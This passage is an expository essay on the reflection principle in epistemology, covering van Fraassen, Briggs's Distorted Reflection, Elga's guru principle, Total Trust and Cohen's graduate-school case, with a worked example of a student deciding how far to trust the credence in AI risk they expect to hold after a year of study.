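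Briggs therefore treats Shangri-La like the spaghetti dinner, as a case in which you expect not to conditionalize. But it is hard to see what you should do differently on arrival, so you can apparently expect to depart from conditionalization without expecting to make a mistake. Philosophers still disagree about the example. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, dispute that Arntzenius's cases reveal limits to conditionalization and reflection.

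### The small-town scientist

In each case so far, the later credence is a worse guide than the present one. Bovens (1995), in *P and i will believe that not-p*, suggested an example in which the later credence should be the better guide, and Briggs adapts it. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. The scientist knows that most small-town scientists who think they have made such a discovery rightly come to doubt it after three months, and therefore suspects that their own credence will soon be 0.01. Should they lower their credence now?

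It may seem that a scientist who expects evidence against a hypothesis should stand by it until the evidence arrives, because expecting evidence is different from having it.

Briggs holds that the scientist's present credence should match the credence they expect to have later. The scientist expects to conditionalize, and expects the coming evidence to be true. So if a finding would lower their credence in the hypothesis to 0.01, their present credence in the hypothesis conditional on that finding is already 0.01. Suppose they are 90 percent sure they will get such a finding, and would otherwise end up with a credence of 0.95. Their present credence should then be 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.104.

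To keep a credence of 0.80, the scientist would have to think the fall to 0.01 much less likely. That fall would raise their credence that the hypothesis is false from 0.20 to 0.99, so under the averaging rule its probability can be at most 0.20 / 0.99, or about one in five. Briggs notes that the principle doesn't require the scientist to expect the same outcome as their colleagues. They may have some reason to think their own evidence is better. But they can't accept that they will probably come to have justified doubts and remain as confident as before.

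Briggs expects some readers to find this conclusion counterintuitive, and suggests that they may have a different case in mind. If the scientist thinks the coming evidence may be untrue, the example resembles the version of LSQ in which people hallucinate. If the scientist thinks it may mislead them, the example resembles a conversation with the persuasive magician. The principle doesn't apply to either case. A scientist may also have practical reasons to stay confident, but these would not be reasons to think the hypothesis true. Their career might depend on their confidence, or science might progress faster if individuals believed in their hypotheses more strongly than the evidence warranted.

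The scientist already has a reason to be less confident of the hypothesis, even though the new findings have yet to arrive. Other small-town scientists have made apparent discoveries like this one, and few of those discoveries survived three months of scrutiny.

### Ulysses and the appeal to vague opinion

Van Fraassen's 1995 article considers most of these troublesome cases under the heading of Ulysses and the sirens. Before he sails past them, Ulysses believes that steering toward the rocks would be disastrous. He also believes that once he hears the sirens' song, he will think that steering toward the rocks leads to peace and happiness. He therefore arranges for his crew to tie him to the mast. (Van Fraassen remarks that the *Odyssey* tells the story as if Ulysses had no inner life, and that readers supply these beliefs for him.)

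If Ulysses is rational and violates the reflection principle, the principle can't be a requirement of rationality. Van Fraassen tries to defend the principle without revising it, so he has to show that Ulysses either is not rational or does not violate it.

Before facing that challenge, he considers cases that he thinks the principle can accommodate more easily, including memory loss. In his version of Talbott's example, he is sure that he had a croissant for breakfast today, but in a year it will seem unlikely that he had one that day. He answers that in a year he should claim to know roughly how many croissants he was eating per week, and to have no opinion about any single day. Such a completely vague opinion covers every credence from 0 to 1. Today's high credence falls within that range, so the range principle is satisfied.

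Van Fraassen gives a similar answer about whether croissants are healthy, a question on which he keeps changing his mind. He has just read a convincing article and has a credence of 0.98 that they are. Most of the exact credences he might have later are lower, and their average could be much lower. But he may well expect to be vague by then, and to say only that the odds are at least one to nine in favor. That would allow any credence from 0.1 to 1, including his present one. The small-town scientist could give this answer only by denying that they will end up with a definite credence of 0.01.

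The reply works when people are vague about such things, as they often are, but Talbott's diner has little reason to be. They will know only that they eat spaghetti one night in ten, so 0.10 is the natural credence to have. Van Fraassen also admits in a note that appealing to vagueness does not work for a person who is completely certain now and sees some chance of later having a definitely lower opinion. Credences cannot exceed 1, so if there is a real chance that the later credence will be below 1, the average of the possible later credences must be below 1 too. The visitor to Shangri-La is certain now and expects to fall to 1/2. Since the route was determined by a fair coin toss, it would be strange for them to have no definite opinion on arrival.

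Van Fraassen also challenges anyone who rejects the principle in such cases. By the rules of probability, today's credence must be an average of one's credences given the various opinions one might hold later. He sees three ways to meet this requirement. One can obey the reflection principle. One can treat the later opinions as irrelevant to the facts, though he wonders why one would then bother to form them. Or one can give them some weight and adjust the numbers until the average comes out right. If forgetting is supposed to save effort, this last option would probably defeat its purpose.

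The diner can choose the second option and answer his question. Their future credence of 0.10 is no evidence tonight about what is on the plate. It will still be worth having when the time comes, because it will be the best they can do with what they remember.

### The death-and-disability defense

Cases involving drugs need a different reply. If I believe that I will be dead at some later time, I expect to have no credences then, so the principle does not apply. Van Fraassen extends this to comas and severe brain damage, and then to some cases in which a person can still talk. When he imagines himself talking in his sleep, or repeating with every sign of conviction what a torturer has dictated or a hypnotist has planted in his mind, he does not think of himself as expressing his opinions. The principle concerns only opinions that will be genuinely his, so on this view someone on LSQ who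 says they can fly is not a counterexample.

In 1988, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that the principle should cover only changes of mind that the person considers reasonable. Van Fraassen classes this as a revision. His own defense leaves the principle unchanged and depends on which later states of mind count as opinions.

Van Fraassen admits that the line is hard to draw. He imagines a dinner with an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine, a rum tart and a brandy, after which he speaks confidently of his ability to drive home. The drinker in Maher's example regards such overconfidence as truly their own. Van Fraassen finds Maher's example unrealistic. He thinks nobody is completely sure what ten drinks will do to them, since drink can also make people underconfident or depressed, and people don't think of its effects as very different from those of more extreme cases. But he concedes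 that less eccentric examples fall on the same continuum, and that this defense does not clearly answer them.

Uncertainty about the effects of drink does little to help the principle. You still violate the principle if you are unsure how the evening will affect you but think that, if you end up certain you can drive safely, there is only a 10 percent chance that you will be right.

It is also hard to deny that the drinker has an opinion, since they would bet on it and may pick up the car keys because of it. If the only reason to disown that opinion is that drink produced it, then one is sorting later credences by whether one approves of their origin, as Jeffrey suggested. Van Fraassen and Jeffrey would both tell someone who expects to take LSQ to ignore the credence it will give them. The defense therefore restricts the principle in practice without changing its wording. It also does not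 apply to the diner or the visitor to Shangri-La, who will be sober and in control of their own thoughts.

### The integrity defense

Many influences leave people able to think, and van Fraassen deals with these by distinguishing between predicting what one will do and committing oneself to it. If you look after your department's cookie fund and a colleague asks whether you will pocket some of the money, you will be offended, and if you answer at all you will say no. He also imagines proposing marriage to someone who replies that they fully intend to marry him, and that statistically 78 percent of such intentions lead to marriage when circumstances allow. The figure may be correct, but someone who answers this way no longer seems to know what they are going to do.

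He applies the idea to belief with a joke he credits to graffiti in a Princeton washroom. Suppose you are not a materialist, but your scientific team has established that materialism, roughly the view that everything is physical, results from a dietary deficiency. You have also found that your diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. It seems you should expect to become a materialist, and under the reflection principle you should then move toward materialism today because of a discovery about food.

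Van Fraassen thinks we all know the scientist should say that, being forewarned, they will take care to change their mind about materialism only for good reasons. Scientists who say this refuse to treat their future opinions as something that merely happens to them, like gray hair. If they keep this commitment, the opinions they hold in five years will deserve some trust.

To show that this is not hopelessly optimistic, he describes people who can predict rain from the pain of their chilblains, which are sore swellings caused by cold. If the chilblains get worse, these people wait for more pain before predicting rain. They may still feel inclined to predict it sooner, but they don't automatically accept that inclination as their considered opinion. In the same way, the scientist may come to feel more sympathy for materialism and make allowance for the diet.

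The deficiency might also destroy the ability to make such allowances. Van Fraassen says that the scientist would then be at the mercy of irrational impulses and would no longer hold considered opinions, so the death-and-disability defense would apply. He concludes that every supposed counterexample faces a dilemma. Either the person will be able to manage their opinions, and integrity requires them to commit to doing so, or they won't, and what they say will not express a genuine opinion. He applies this to Christensen's example of a person who foresees developing a Messiah complex. That person need only promise never to conclude on insufficient grounds that they are the Messiah.

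Maher had criticized an earlier, 1984 version of this argument, which compared violating the principle to saying that one might break a promise to marry. People who expect to break a promise expect to act against their own commitment, whereas people who violate the reflection principle may expect to act in line with their later credences, even though they don't endorse those credences now. Maher thinks violating the principle is more like telling someone, "If I ever decided to marry you, I would be making a foolish choice," which a person of integrity can say. The 1995 version partly avoids this objection because it requires a commitment to a way of revising one's opinions, which a person could fail to keep.

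In 1994, Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock invented a character called Rational Joe, whom this kind of integrity suits. He sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he corrects his errors as soon as he notices them, and he expects to overestimate the support for a claim as often as he underestimates it. His expected future credence is therefore a fair guide to what he should believe now. Briggs replies that many of us have faults we suspect we cannot correct, and that copying Rational Joe would be as unwise for us as copying angels who never apologize because they never do wrong. Van Fraassen also allows for mistakes, provided they don't lead away from the truth in a predictable direction. The harder case is a person who foresees the direction of their error but will be unable to correct it.

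### Influences that escape notice

People with chilblains can adjust their forecasts because they find out whether it rains, but the scientist has no similar way to check whether materialism is true. After a few years on the deficient diet, the scientist would have to judge how much of their new sympathy for materialism came from arguments and how much from the diet, which might work by making the arguments seem better. Resolving to change their mind only for good reasons would not protect the scientist, who could become a materialist entirely because of the diet and sincerely believe that they had kept their word.

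They would do better to adopt a rule in advance, such as discounting any new enthusiasm for materialism by a fixed amount for as long as the diet lasts. Such a rule can work even if they never feel the influence. But they would have to keep accepting it, and how well people resist an influence after being warned about it is an empirical question. Ulysses relies on ropes rather than a resolution, and they will hold him whatever he comes to think of them.

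The disability defense may not cover the scientist either. Van Fraassen describes disabled thinkers as out of control and driven by strong impulses. But a person under an unnoticed influence may read carefully, answer objections and change their mind on points of detail. To call them disabled, their earlier self would have to rely on a forecast of what they will end up believing.

Van Fraassen considers how a person could respond to onlookers who say that the sirens' song will give them a certain false belief. The person can insist that they will prove the onlookers wrong, give up on managing their opinions rationally, or conclude that they won't have a genuine opinion on the matter. He does not allow a rational person to reply that they will genuinely hold the belief, be unable to prevent it, and be mistaken. Yet this seems the most accurate thing to say about many ordinary influences, including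 the drinks at dinner.

Van Fraassen eventually takes a softer view of violating the principle. A person may expect to be capable of managing their opinions and still prefer to give in to temptation, much as people cheat on their taxes while thinking it wrong. He considers this irrational but human, and usually permissible. He suggests that he and his critics may disagree only about who deserves to be called "rational".

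Beardman (2013), in *A non-factualist defense of the reflection principle*, defends the principle in another way. Beardman agrees with the general view that people who fall short of the ideal need not treat their later selves as authorities, but takes the principle to be about what it means to avow a belief rather than about reasons for holding one. If that is right, the counterexamples may not refute the principle, but it would no longer be a guide to how far to trust an expected belief.

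The person considering a year's study of AI risk needs such advice. At the end of the year they will be lucid, well read and able to give reasons for a credence of 0.40, so they can hardly deny that it will be their own opinion. Resolving to study carefully won't tell them whether the argument, when it later strikes them as strong, is strong or only seems so because they have spent a year among people who accept it. If they expect only to learn true things and to weigh them properly, they are in the position of the small-town scientist and should match their expected future credence now. If they expect the year to leave them too confident, they have good reason not to, whatever van Fraassen's principle requires.

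## How to discount a belief one expects to hold

A student who expects a year of study to leave them overconfident shouldn't adopt their later credence unchanged. But they may not want to ignore it either, since biased people can still learn. Briggs's formula for such cases takes the later credence and subtracts the amount by which the person expects it to be too high. It extends a simpler rule for people who are certain that nothing will go wrong.

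### Qualified Reflection

That simpler rule, Qualified Reflection, keeps the 1984 equation, Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r, but binds only people who meet two conditions. Let B be any body of evidence that might turn out to be everything the person learns between now and the later time. The condition of sound updating is that they are certain their later credence in A given B will equal their present credence in A given B:

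Cr0(Cr0(A | B) = Cr1(A | B)) = 1

The condition of true evidence is that, supposing they become certain of B, they are certain that B is true:

Cr0(B | Cr1(B) = 1) = 1

The traveler waiting for news of the evening train fails the condition of sound updating if they think they may panic, and the condition of true evidence if they think a prankster may send them a false report of snow.

The proof is similar to the derivation from conditionalization, with the two conditions providing what that derivation assumed. The person will receive exactly one body of evidence, and it will be true, so supposing that they will become certain of a body of evidence B is equivalent to supposing B. If they update soundly, a body of evidence can lead them to credence r in A only if their present credence in A, given that evidence, is already r. The average over all such bodies of evidence is therefore also r.

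Briggs regards Qualified Reflection as a requirement of coherence, but few people can use it, because it doesn't apply to anyone who thinks there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they will misjudge their evidence.

### Hall's and Elga's conditions

Other philosophers had already suggested similar restrictions in words. In 1999 Ned Hall proposed that people treat their later selves as experts if they expect to receive true evidence and to respond to it rationally. Briggs's two conditions together express the same idea. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, asks whether people can trust their later memory and judgment. Briggs equates this with sound updating, which does not require the evidence to be true. A person with an excellent memory and good judgment who unwittingly spends a year reading forged documents would meet Elga's condition, as Briggs summarizes it, but not Hall's.

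Elga also has a proposal for people who expect to lose information. Suppose you have secretly seeded the clouds to make rain, and a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. You might think the forecaster's judgment is perfect and still reject the figure. You should instead adopt the probability the forecaster would give if they knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you trust in this way a guru, and uses "expert" only for one whose opinion you would adopt as it stands.

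The same approach works for a later self. Let C be the credence function you might have later, and let X be what you know now but will have lost by then. If you trust your later judgment, then

Cr0(A | my later credence function is C) = C(A | X)

In Talbott's example, a diner eating spaghetti tonight will forget the meal, and expects to have a credence of 0.10 later that they ate it. But their later self would be nearly certain of it if reminded of what was on the plate, so the diner can stay confident now. Qualified Reflection offers no guidance here. Elga thinks a principle should give guidance in such cases, because a later opinion still bears on the present one even when it rests on less information.

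You need a further correction if you expect to lose track of the time. In Elga's example, you are waiting for a train that you think has a 50 percent chance of coming. If it does come, it will come in exactly an hour. You have no watch, so after 55 minutes you will suspect that the hour is already up, and your credence that the train will come will have dropped to perhaps 0.40. You can foresee this drop, but it is no reason to be less confident now. Your current credence should match the one you would have at that moment if you also knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed.

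These corrections work only if the later self would reach the right answer given the missing information, so they don't help when the later self has poor judgment. Elga thinks complete trust in anyone's judgment is rarely reasonable. If a good forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that they had gone mad. Briggs likewise allows a person to trust some later credences and not others. When a hypothesis is hard to verify, a later credence of 0.45 in it may well come from careful observation, but complete certainty is more likely to come from a mistake.

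### The expected departure

For people who cannot be certain of sound updating and true evidence, Briggs proposes Distorted Reflection:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D

D is the expected departure, the amount by which one expects the later credence to exceed what the evidence will support. To calculate it, one lists each way of ending at r, along with the evidence one would have in that case. Call any such combination W. The later credence is too high by r − Cr0(A | W), and D is the average of these excesses, each weighted by how likely W is on the supposition that one ends at r:

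D = Σ (r − Cr0(A | W)) × Cr0(W | Cr1(A) = r)

Suppose the traveler relies on an app that always reports snow when there is snow, but also reports it on a random 10 percent of snowless evenings. If the app reports snow, the traveler will believe it, and their credence in a late train will rise to 0.75. For the traveler, the probability of a true report of snow is 0.20, and that of a false one is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. A credence of 0.75 is correct if the report is true, but too high by 0.625 if it is false, because the train then has only a 0.125 chance of being late. False reports make up 0.08 / 0.28, or two-sevenths, of all reports of snow, so D is 2/7 × 0.625, or about 0.18. On the supposition that they will end at 0.75, the traveler's credence in a late train should therefore be about 0.75 − 0.18 = 0.57.

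D can be negative. The diner expects to be far too doubtful about tonight's spaghetti, so subtracting D raises the later credence of 0.10 to near certainty. With a drug like LSQ, which affects people in the same way whether or not they can fly, subtracting D removes the entire increase and leaves the present credence unchanged.

Distorted Reflection follows from the probability rules alone. D works out to r minus Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r), so nobody with consistent credences can violate the formula, and it can't be used to show that anyone trusts themselves too much or too little. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also follows from the probability rules but is useful because it expresses a hard quantity in terms of easier ones. Once you know what evidence a person will have, learning that they will end at r usually adds no information about A. In that case, you only have to judge what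 each body of evidence supports and how likely the person is to have it.

### The magician and Rational Joe

In a simple example from Maher, a magician named Persi will report how a fair coin landed. You are 90 percent sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knew, a 5 percent chance that he guessed correctly and a 5 percent chance that he guessed wrong. His report supports a credence of 0.95, but you will have a credence of 1, so D is 0.05. Your credence in heads now, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95.

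Briggs then varies the case so that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, though you will believe him either way. He has a 0.05 chance of reporting heads quickly, which supports a credence of only 0.5, and a 0.45 chance of reporting heads slowly, which supports a credence of 1. The expected departure D is (0.5 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.45) / 0.5, which is again 0.05. You would now make a large mistake occasionally instead of a small one every time. If you learned to notice how fast he talks, D would fall to zero.

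The averaging rule does not detect Persi's influence. You are as likely to end up certain of tails as of heads, so your expected future credence in heads is 0.5, the same as your present credence. Maher's drug, which makes people certain of heads or tails at random, passes this test too, even though D is 0.5 for anyone who ends up certain of heads. The reason is that your present credence is the average of r − D over all the credences you might end up with. Hence

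expected future credence − present credence = the average value of D

With Persi, your overconfidence in heads when he reports heads cancels your overconfidence in tails when he reports tails.

Green and Hitchcock's Rational Joe expects to make errors, but he can't foresee their direction, so they cancel in a similar way. Briggs points out that D can therefore be close to zero even for someone who is sure to make serious mistakes. Such a person obeys the reflection principle because they don't know which way they will err, not because they trust their later judgment.

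Errors that cancel on average may still not cancel for a particular later credence. Suppose Joe's evidence will support a credence of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each equally likely. Whichever it supports, he has a one-in-four chance of ending 0.2 too high and the same chance of ending 0.2 too low. His expected future credence is 0.5, as it should be. But he can reach 0.9 only by overrating evidence that supports 0.7, so D is 0.2 for a later credence of 0.9. Even an unbiased person who ends up with an unusually high credence is more likely than usual to have erred upward. So a student of AI risk who expects their errors to have no particular direction may still have reason to discount a rise from 0.05 to 0.40.

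### Trusting without matching

A later self who is somewhat overconfident may still make better decisions than you would make now. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) builds an account of deference on this idea. On this account, you defer to someone if you would rather have any decision made with their credences than with your own. This requires less than the reflection principle does when the deference concerns a single question.

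In a version of one of their examples, there are four equally likely possibilities. In one, it will rain and an expert is certain of it. In another, it will stay dry and the expert is certain of that. In the remaining two, the expert has a credence of 0.6 in rain, but it will rain in only one of them. So your credence in rain, given that the expert's is 0.6, is 0.5, which violates the reflection principle.

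Now suppose someone offers you a ticket that costs 0.55 and pays 1 if it rains. Your own credence in rain is 0.5, so you would decline. The expert would buy the ticket in three of the four possibilities, gaining 0.45 in two of them and losing 0.55 in the other. Letting the expert decide therefore gains you an average of (0.45 + 0.45 − 0.55 + 0) / 4, or about 0.09. This works because you hand over the decision before finding out what the expert thinks. If you knew that the expert's credence was 0.6, you would do better to decide for yourself.

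Dorst and colleagues prove that, for deference on every question at once, this preference is equivalent to a rule they call Total Trust. For a single claim, the rule requires that

Cr(A | the expert's credence in A is at least t) ≥ t

If the expert's confidence in a claim is at or above some level, yours should be too, and likewise if it is at or below some level. In the example, it rains in two of the three possibilities where the expert's confidence in rain is at least 0.6, and 2/3 is more than 0.6. Total Trust extends the rule from claims to estimates of any quantity. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that trusting the expert and preferring to let the expert decide are also equivalent when deference is limited to one question.

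The account is meant mainly for experts who are unsure whether they deserve deference, and a careful later self could easily be one. Suppose you have credence 0.5 in a claim, and the expert will have credence 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The expert will be closer to the truth than you are in either case, so you should be glad to defer. But if you learned that the expert's credence was 0.9, you would know that the claim was true, and your credence would rise to 1, not 0.9. The averaging rule fails as well, because the expert's expected credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, not your 0.5. A small gap between your present credence and your expected future credence therefore doesn't prove that your later self will be a bad guide.

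A different rule for such experts is to adopt the credence they would have if they learned what their own opinions were. Dorst and colleagues associate this rule with Elga's guru principle, and object that it permits you to defer to someone who is always wrong. Suppose the expert will have credence 0.2 in a claim if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Anyone who learned that the expert's credence was 0.2, including the expert, could infer that the claim was true. You and the expert would then agree, as the rule requires, even though the expert would lose every even-money bet on the claim.

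### Conviction as an instrument reading

To work out D from its definition, a person has to know what evidence they might receive. Someone about to spend a year studying AI risk can't list the arguments they have yet to read, but they can treat their own expected conviction as a reading from an instrument. To interpret a smoke alarm, you need to know how often it goes off with and without a fire, but not how it works.

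The student has a credence of 0.05 that the main argument is sound, and will have a credence of 0.40 if a year of study converts them. Suppose the year has an 80 percent chance of converting them if the argument is sound and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. Imagine 1,000 arguments that initially seem as promising as this one, 50 of which are sound. The year would convert the student to 40 of the 50 sound arguments and 95 of the 950 unsound ones. Conversion therefore supports a credence of 40 / 135, or about 0.30. The expected departure is the difference between this and the 0.40 the student would hold, or about 0.10.

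The calculation is quicker with odds. Conversion is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 times as probable if the argument is sound as if it is unsound, and this number is the likelihood ratio. The student's present odds that the argument is sound are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8 / 27, again about 0.30.

If the year would convert the student 60 percent of the time even when the argument was unsound, the likelihood ratio would be 0.80 / 0.60, or about 1.33. Conversion would then support a credence of about 0.066, and D would be about 0.33. If the two rates were equal, conversion would give the student no reason to move from the original 0.05. The table below compares these cases with a study that would deserve the student's full trust.

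| Converts if sound | Converts if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Credence conversion supports | D on conversion | Expected credence after study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.3% | 12.7 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.066 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The last column assumes that a student who doesn't convert will lower their credence by the right amount. With rates of 80 and 60 percent, the overall chance of conversion is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.61. A student who remains unconvinced should end with a credence of about 0.026. The student's expected credence after the study is 0.61 × 0.40 + 0.39 × 0.026, or about 0.25, five times their present credence.

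A student with this forecast who believes the two rates should keep their credence at 0.05, even though the reflection principle tells them to raise it to 0.25 today. The forecast gives no evidence for the argument. The difference of 0.20 is the 0.61 chance of conversion multiplied by the expected departure of 0.33, so all of it comes from the student's own estimate of how far the study would mislead them. A student who reports the same present credence and the same forecast, but claims to trust the study completely, has inconsistent opinions and must give one up.

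Students who have no definite rates in mind can still check their expectations against the limit on how far a trusted credence can grow. A rise from 0.05 to 0.40 is an eightfold increase, so anyone who trusts their later credence can give that rise at most a one-in-eight chance, or 12.5 percent. Even the study with rates of 80 and 10 percent slightly exceeds this limit, with an overall conversion chance of 13.5 percent.

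A course of study that persuades most people of sound and unsound arguments alike can still be informative, especially when someone finishes it unpersuaded. If it persuades 80 percent of people when the argument is sound and 60 percent when it is unsound, conversion raises the odds that the argument is sound by a third, while remaining unconvinced cuts them in half.

How much the discount matters also depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the argument has at least a 20 percent chance of being sound. A converted student, whose credence is 0.40, will favor it. With rates of 80 and 10 percent, the student can approve of that choice in advance, because conversion supports a credence of 0.30. They don't fully trust their later self in the sense Dorst and colleagues define, which would require conversion to support 0.40, but they would object only to precautions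 with thresholds between 0.30 and 0.40. With rates of 80 and 60 percent, they would object to precautions with thresholds between 0.066 and 0.40, including this one.

### Estimating the conversion rates

These rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. Elga does not try to say how reliable any particular adviser is, but does argue that you should assess an adviser independently of your own reasoning about the disputed question, and take into account the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose you think that when you and a friend disagree in very hot weather, there is an 80 percent chance that your friend is the one who is wrong, because heat muddles their thinking. When such a disagreement arises, you should be 80 percent confident that your friend is mistaken. The student could likewise ask how well they usually judge arguments when they are tired, or when everyone around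 them agrees.

Elga supports the independence requirement with a case about horse racing. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a long series of races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. You never learn the official results. If you were entitled to be 70 percent confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed, after many disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge. That conclusion would be absurd, because you would have learned nothing about either person's accuracy.

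A student could make the same mistake about their later self. They might reason that because the argument is probably unsound, a year that persuaded them of it must be an unreliable way to judge arguments. They could then dismiss any study that changed their mind. They can reasonably start with a credence of 0.05, but they need a basis other than that credence for the 60 percent rate. For example, similar periods of immersion might have convinced them, or people like them, of claims that later proved false.

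Even with good records of this kind, nobody can observe both how often the argument about AI risk would persuade people if it were sound and how often it would if it were unsound, because it is only one or the other. People have to estimate at least one of these rates from experience with other arguments, and they may disagree about which ones are similar enough to count.

It is also hard to set aside one's reasoning about a single question when that question is connected to many others. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed related issues, such as whether people have souls and when doctors may withhold treatment, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of them. Ann therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, even after setting aside her reasoning about abortion. Elga thinks this is legitimate, and that it explains why people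 needn't suspend judgment whenever intelligent friends disagree with them.

If the student is allowed to reason like Ann, they can find fault with almost any conversion. Someone who comes to accept the argument for AI risk will probably also have changed their mind about how quickly AI will improve and how easily people could control it. Their earlier self could count each of these changes as a further mistake and conclude that the later self is an unreliable judge. But some of these changes may be what the student was supposed to learn during the year. To discount these changes, the student needs independent reasons to trust their present views on the related questions, and a beginner may have few.

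### When conversion is certain

Now suppose the student is certain that the year will convert them whether or not the argument is sound. Both rates are 100 percent and the likelihood ratio is 1. Since supposing something of which one is already certain changes nothing, the student's credence in the argument, on the supposition that they will end at 0.40, is just their present credence. Distorted Reflection becomes

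Cr0(A) = 0.40 − D

A student who trusts the study completely has a D of zero, so they should already have a credence of 0.40. They may still learn a great deal during the year, including why the argument deserves that credence, but they have no reason to wait until then to change their mind. A student who stays at 0.05 has a D of 0.35, and the conversion will give them no reason to change their credence. Someone who expects the study to be half right has a D of 0.20 and should have a credence of 0.20 both before and after learning that the conversion has taken place.

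Finding out that conversion is certain can itself be informative. A student might be unsure whether the year of study will persuade them, and then hear that it persuades everyone. This news favors the argument if sound arguments are more likely than unsound ones to persuade everyone who studies them. But the student should adjust their credence when they hear the news, and should not count it again when they are persuaded.

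## When study changes one's standards of evidence

A person needs some view of what the evidence supports to call a later credence too high. A long course of study may change that view by altering the student's standards of evidence, which are the rules, explicit or not, they use to decide how strongly evidence supports a claim. The student can then choose between the old standards and the new ones, and may reach different conclusions about whether the study was a good idea depending on which they use.

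### William James University

Briggs illustrates the problem with an imaginary William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief. Like James, they think people may sometimes choose to believe what the evidence does not settle. In the example, you are deciding whether to enroll in a PhD program there. You are agnostic about God's existence, with a credence of 0.50, and you are 90 percent confident that if you enroll you will become a theist, with a credence of 0.90. The reflection principle requires you to have a credence of 0.90 in God's existence on the supposition that your later credence will be 0.90. Briggs thinks this is bad advice as it stands, because enrolling in a university is not evidence that God exists.

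What you should think instead depends on what you expect the program to do to you. If you expect it to ruin your judgment, you expect not to conditionalize, so Qualified Reflection does not apply. If the professors would be just as likely to convert you whether or not God exists, your credence that God exists should stay at 0.50 when you suppose that they will convert you.

The program might instead be a real education. Perhaps you are bad at gathering evidence about God, and the professors will make you sensitive to more sentimental evidence. If you are certain that this evidence will be true and that you will conditionalize on it, you are in the same position as the small-town scientist. If you will end with a credence of 0.90 in God's existence, your credence should then already be 0.90.

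The program might also be a mixture of the two, and Briggs describes two ways this could happen. You might expect to gain the new evidence but slightly overvalue it, ending at 0.90 when it supports only 0.85, so that the expected departure is 0.05. Alternatively, you might not know whether the program will educate you or ruin you. Suppose you think that, if you end at 0.90, there is a three-in-four chance that your evidence supports that figure and a one-in-four chance that it supports only your original 0.50. Your credence now, supposing you will end at 0.90, should be 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80. Briggs compares these cases to the two versions of the magician Persi.

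The forecast limits which of these descriptions you can accept. Since enrolling is not evidence about God, your credence supposing you enroll should equal your credence now. If you regarded the program purely as an education, your present credence would have to be at least 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, whether or not you enrolled. So you can't be an agnostic, expect conversion with 90 percent confidence and trust the program completely.

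If you stay agnostic and keep the forecast, your conversion can support a credence of at most 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56. That maximum requires a program that is certain to convert you if God exists and has an 80 percent chance of converting you if not. The expected departure is therefore at least 0.34, which also rules out the two milder mixtures. To regard the program more favorably, you would have to become less agnostic or less sure that it will convert you.

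### Judging new standards by old ones

This arithmetic shows that some combinations of opinions are inconsistent, but not which opinion to give up. To decide that, you have to judge the program, and you can only judge it by the standards you have now.

Briggs's condition of sound updating assumes that your present response to the evidence is correct. Training in sentimental evidence therefore counts as education only if you already think that the feelings in question would support belief in God if you had them. If your present standards give those feelings no weight, the same training counts as corruption. Briggs acknowledges that the account similarly has no room for an education that leads you to justifiably question conditionalization.

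The expected departure has the same limitation, since it relies on what you now think the evidence would support, and you may be wrong about that. A gambler might believe that after five reds in a row at roulette, the next spin has a 0.70 chance of being black. A course in probability would teach the gambler that the chance is still 18/37, or about 0.49, because 18 of the wheel's 37 pockets are black. By the gambler's present standards, the course would leave them too doubtful of black by 0.21, so they would mistake an improvement for a corruption.

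The gambler can resolve this because their standards also cover which sources to trust. They probably accept that a long record of spins is good evidence about a wheel, and they can check how often black follows five reds. They may also know that people who have taken the course predict the wheel better. If so, knowing that the course will bring them to 0.49 gives the gambler a reason to move toward that figure. Old standards can support new ones in this way when the same test counts as evidence under both.

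It's much harder to find a common test for belief in God. The professors at William James University could point to their graduates' convictions, but an agnostic will want to know whether those convictions are true. The scientist whose diet would produce materialism could say that diet has nothing to do with whether materialism is true. The applicant can't dismiss the professors so easily, because they will have arguments for their standards. A person who expects a year of study to change how they weigh arguments about AI risk is between the gambler and the applicant, because they can check some of what they learn but can't check the main claim in the same way.

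### Cohen's choice of graduate school

Philosophers have mostly asked what people should think when they discover that such an influence has already shaped their beliefs. In 1961, G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work in philosophy. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of their meanings alone, and synthetic sentences, whose truth also depends on the world. Most students at Harvard rejected it. Cohen accepted the distinction, and later realized that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

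Cohen, who grew up in a communist family in Montreal, had the same worry about his politics. In a lecture called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he imagines identical twins separated at birth. One grows up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Roman Catholic. They meet at twenty and argue, but each has heard the other's arguments before and knows how to answer them. Then each realizes that if she had been raised in her sister's place, she would now hold her sister's beliefs. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep their opposing convictions. He adds that people without a twin should be just as troubled, because they can easily imagine one.

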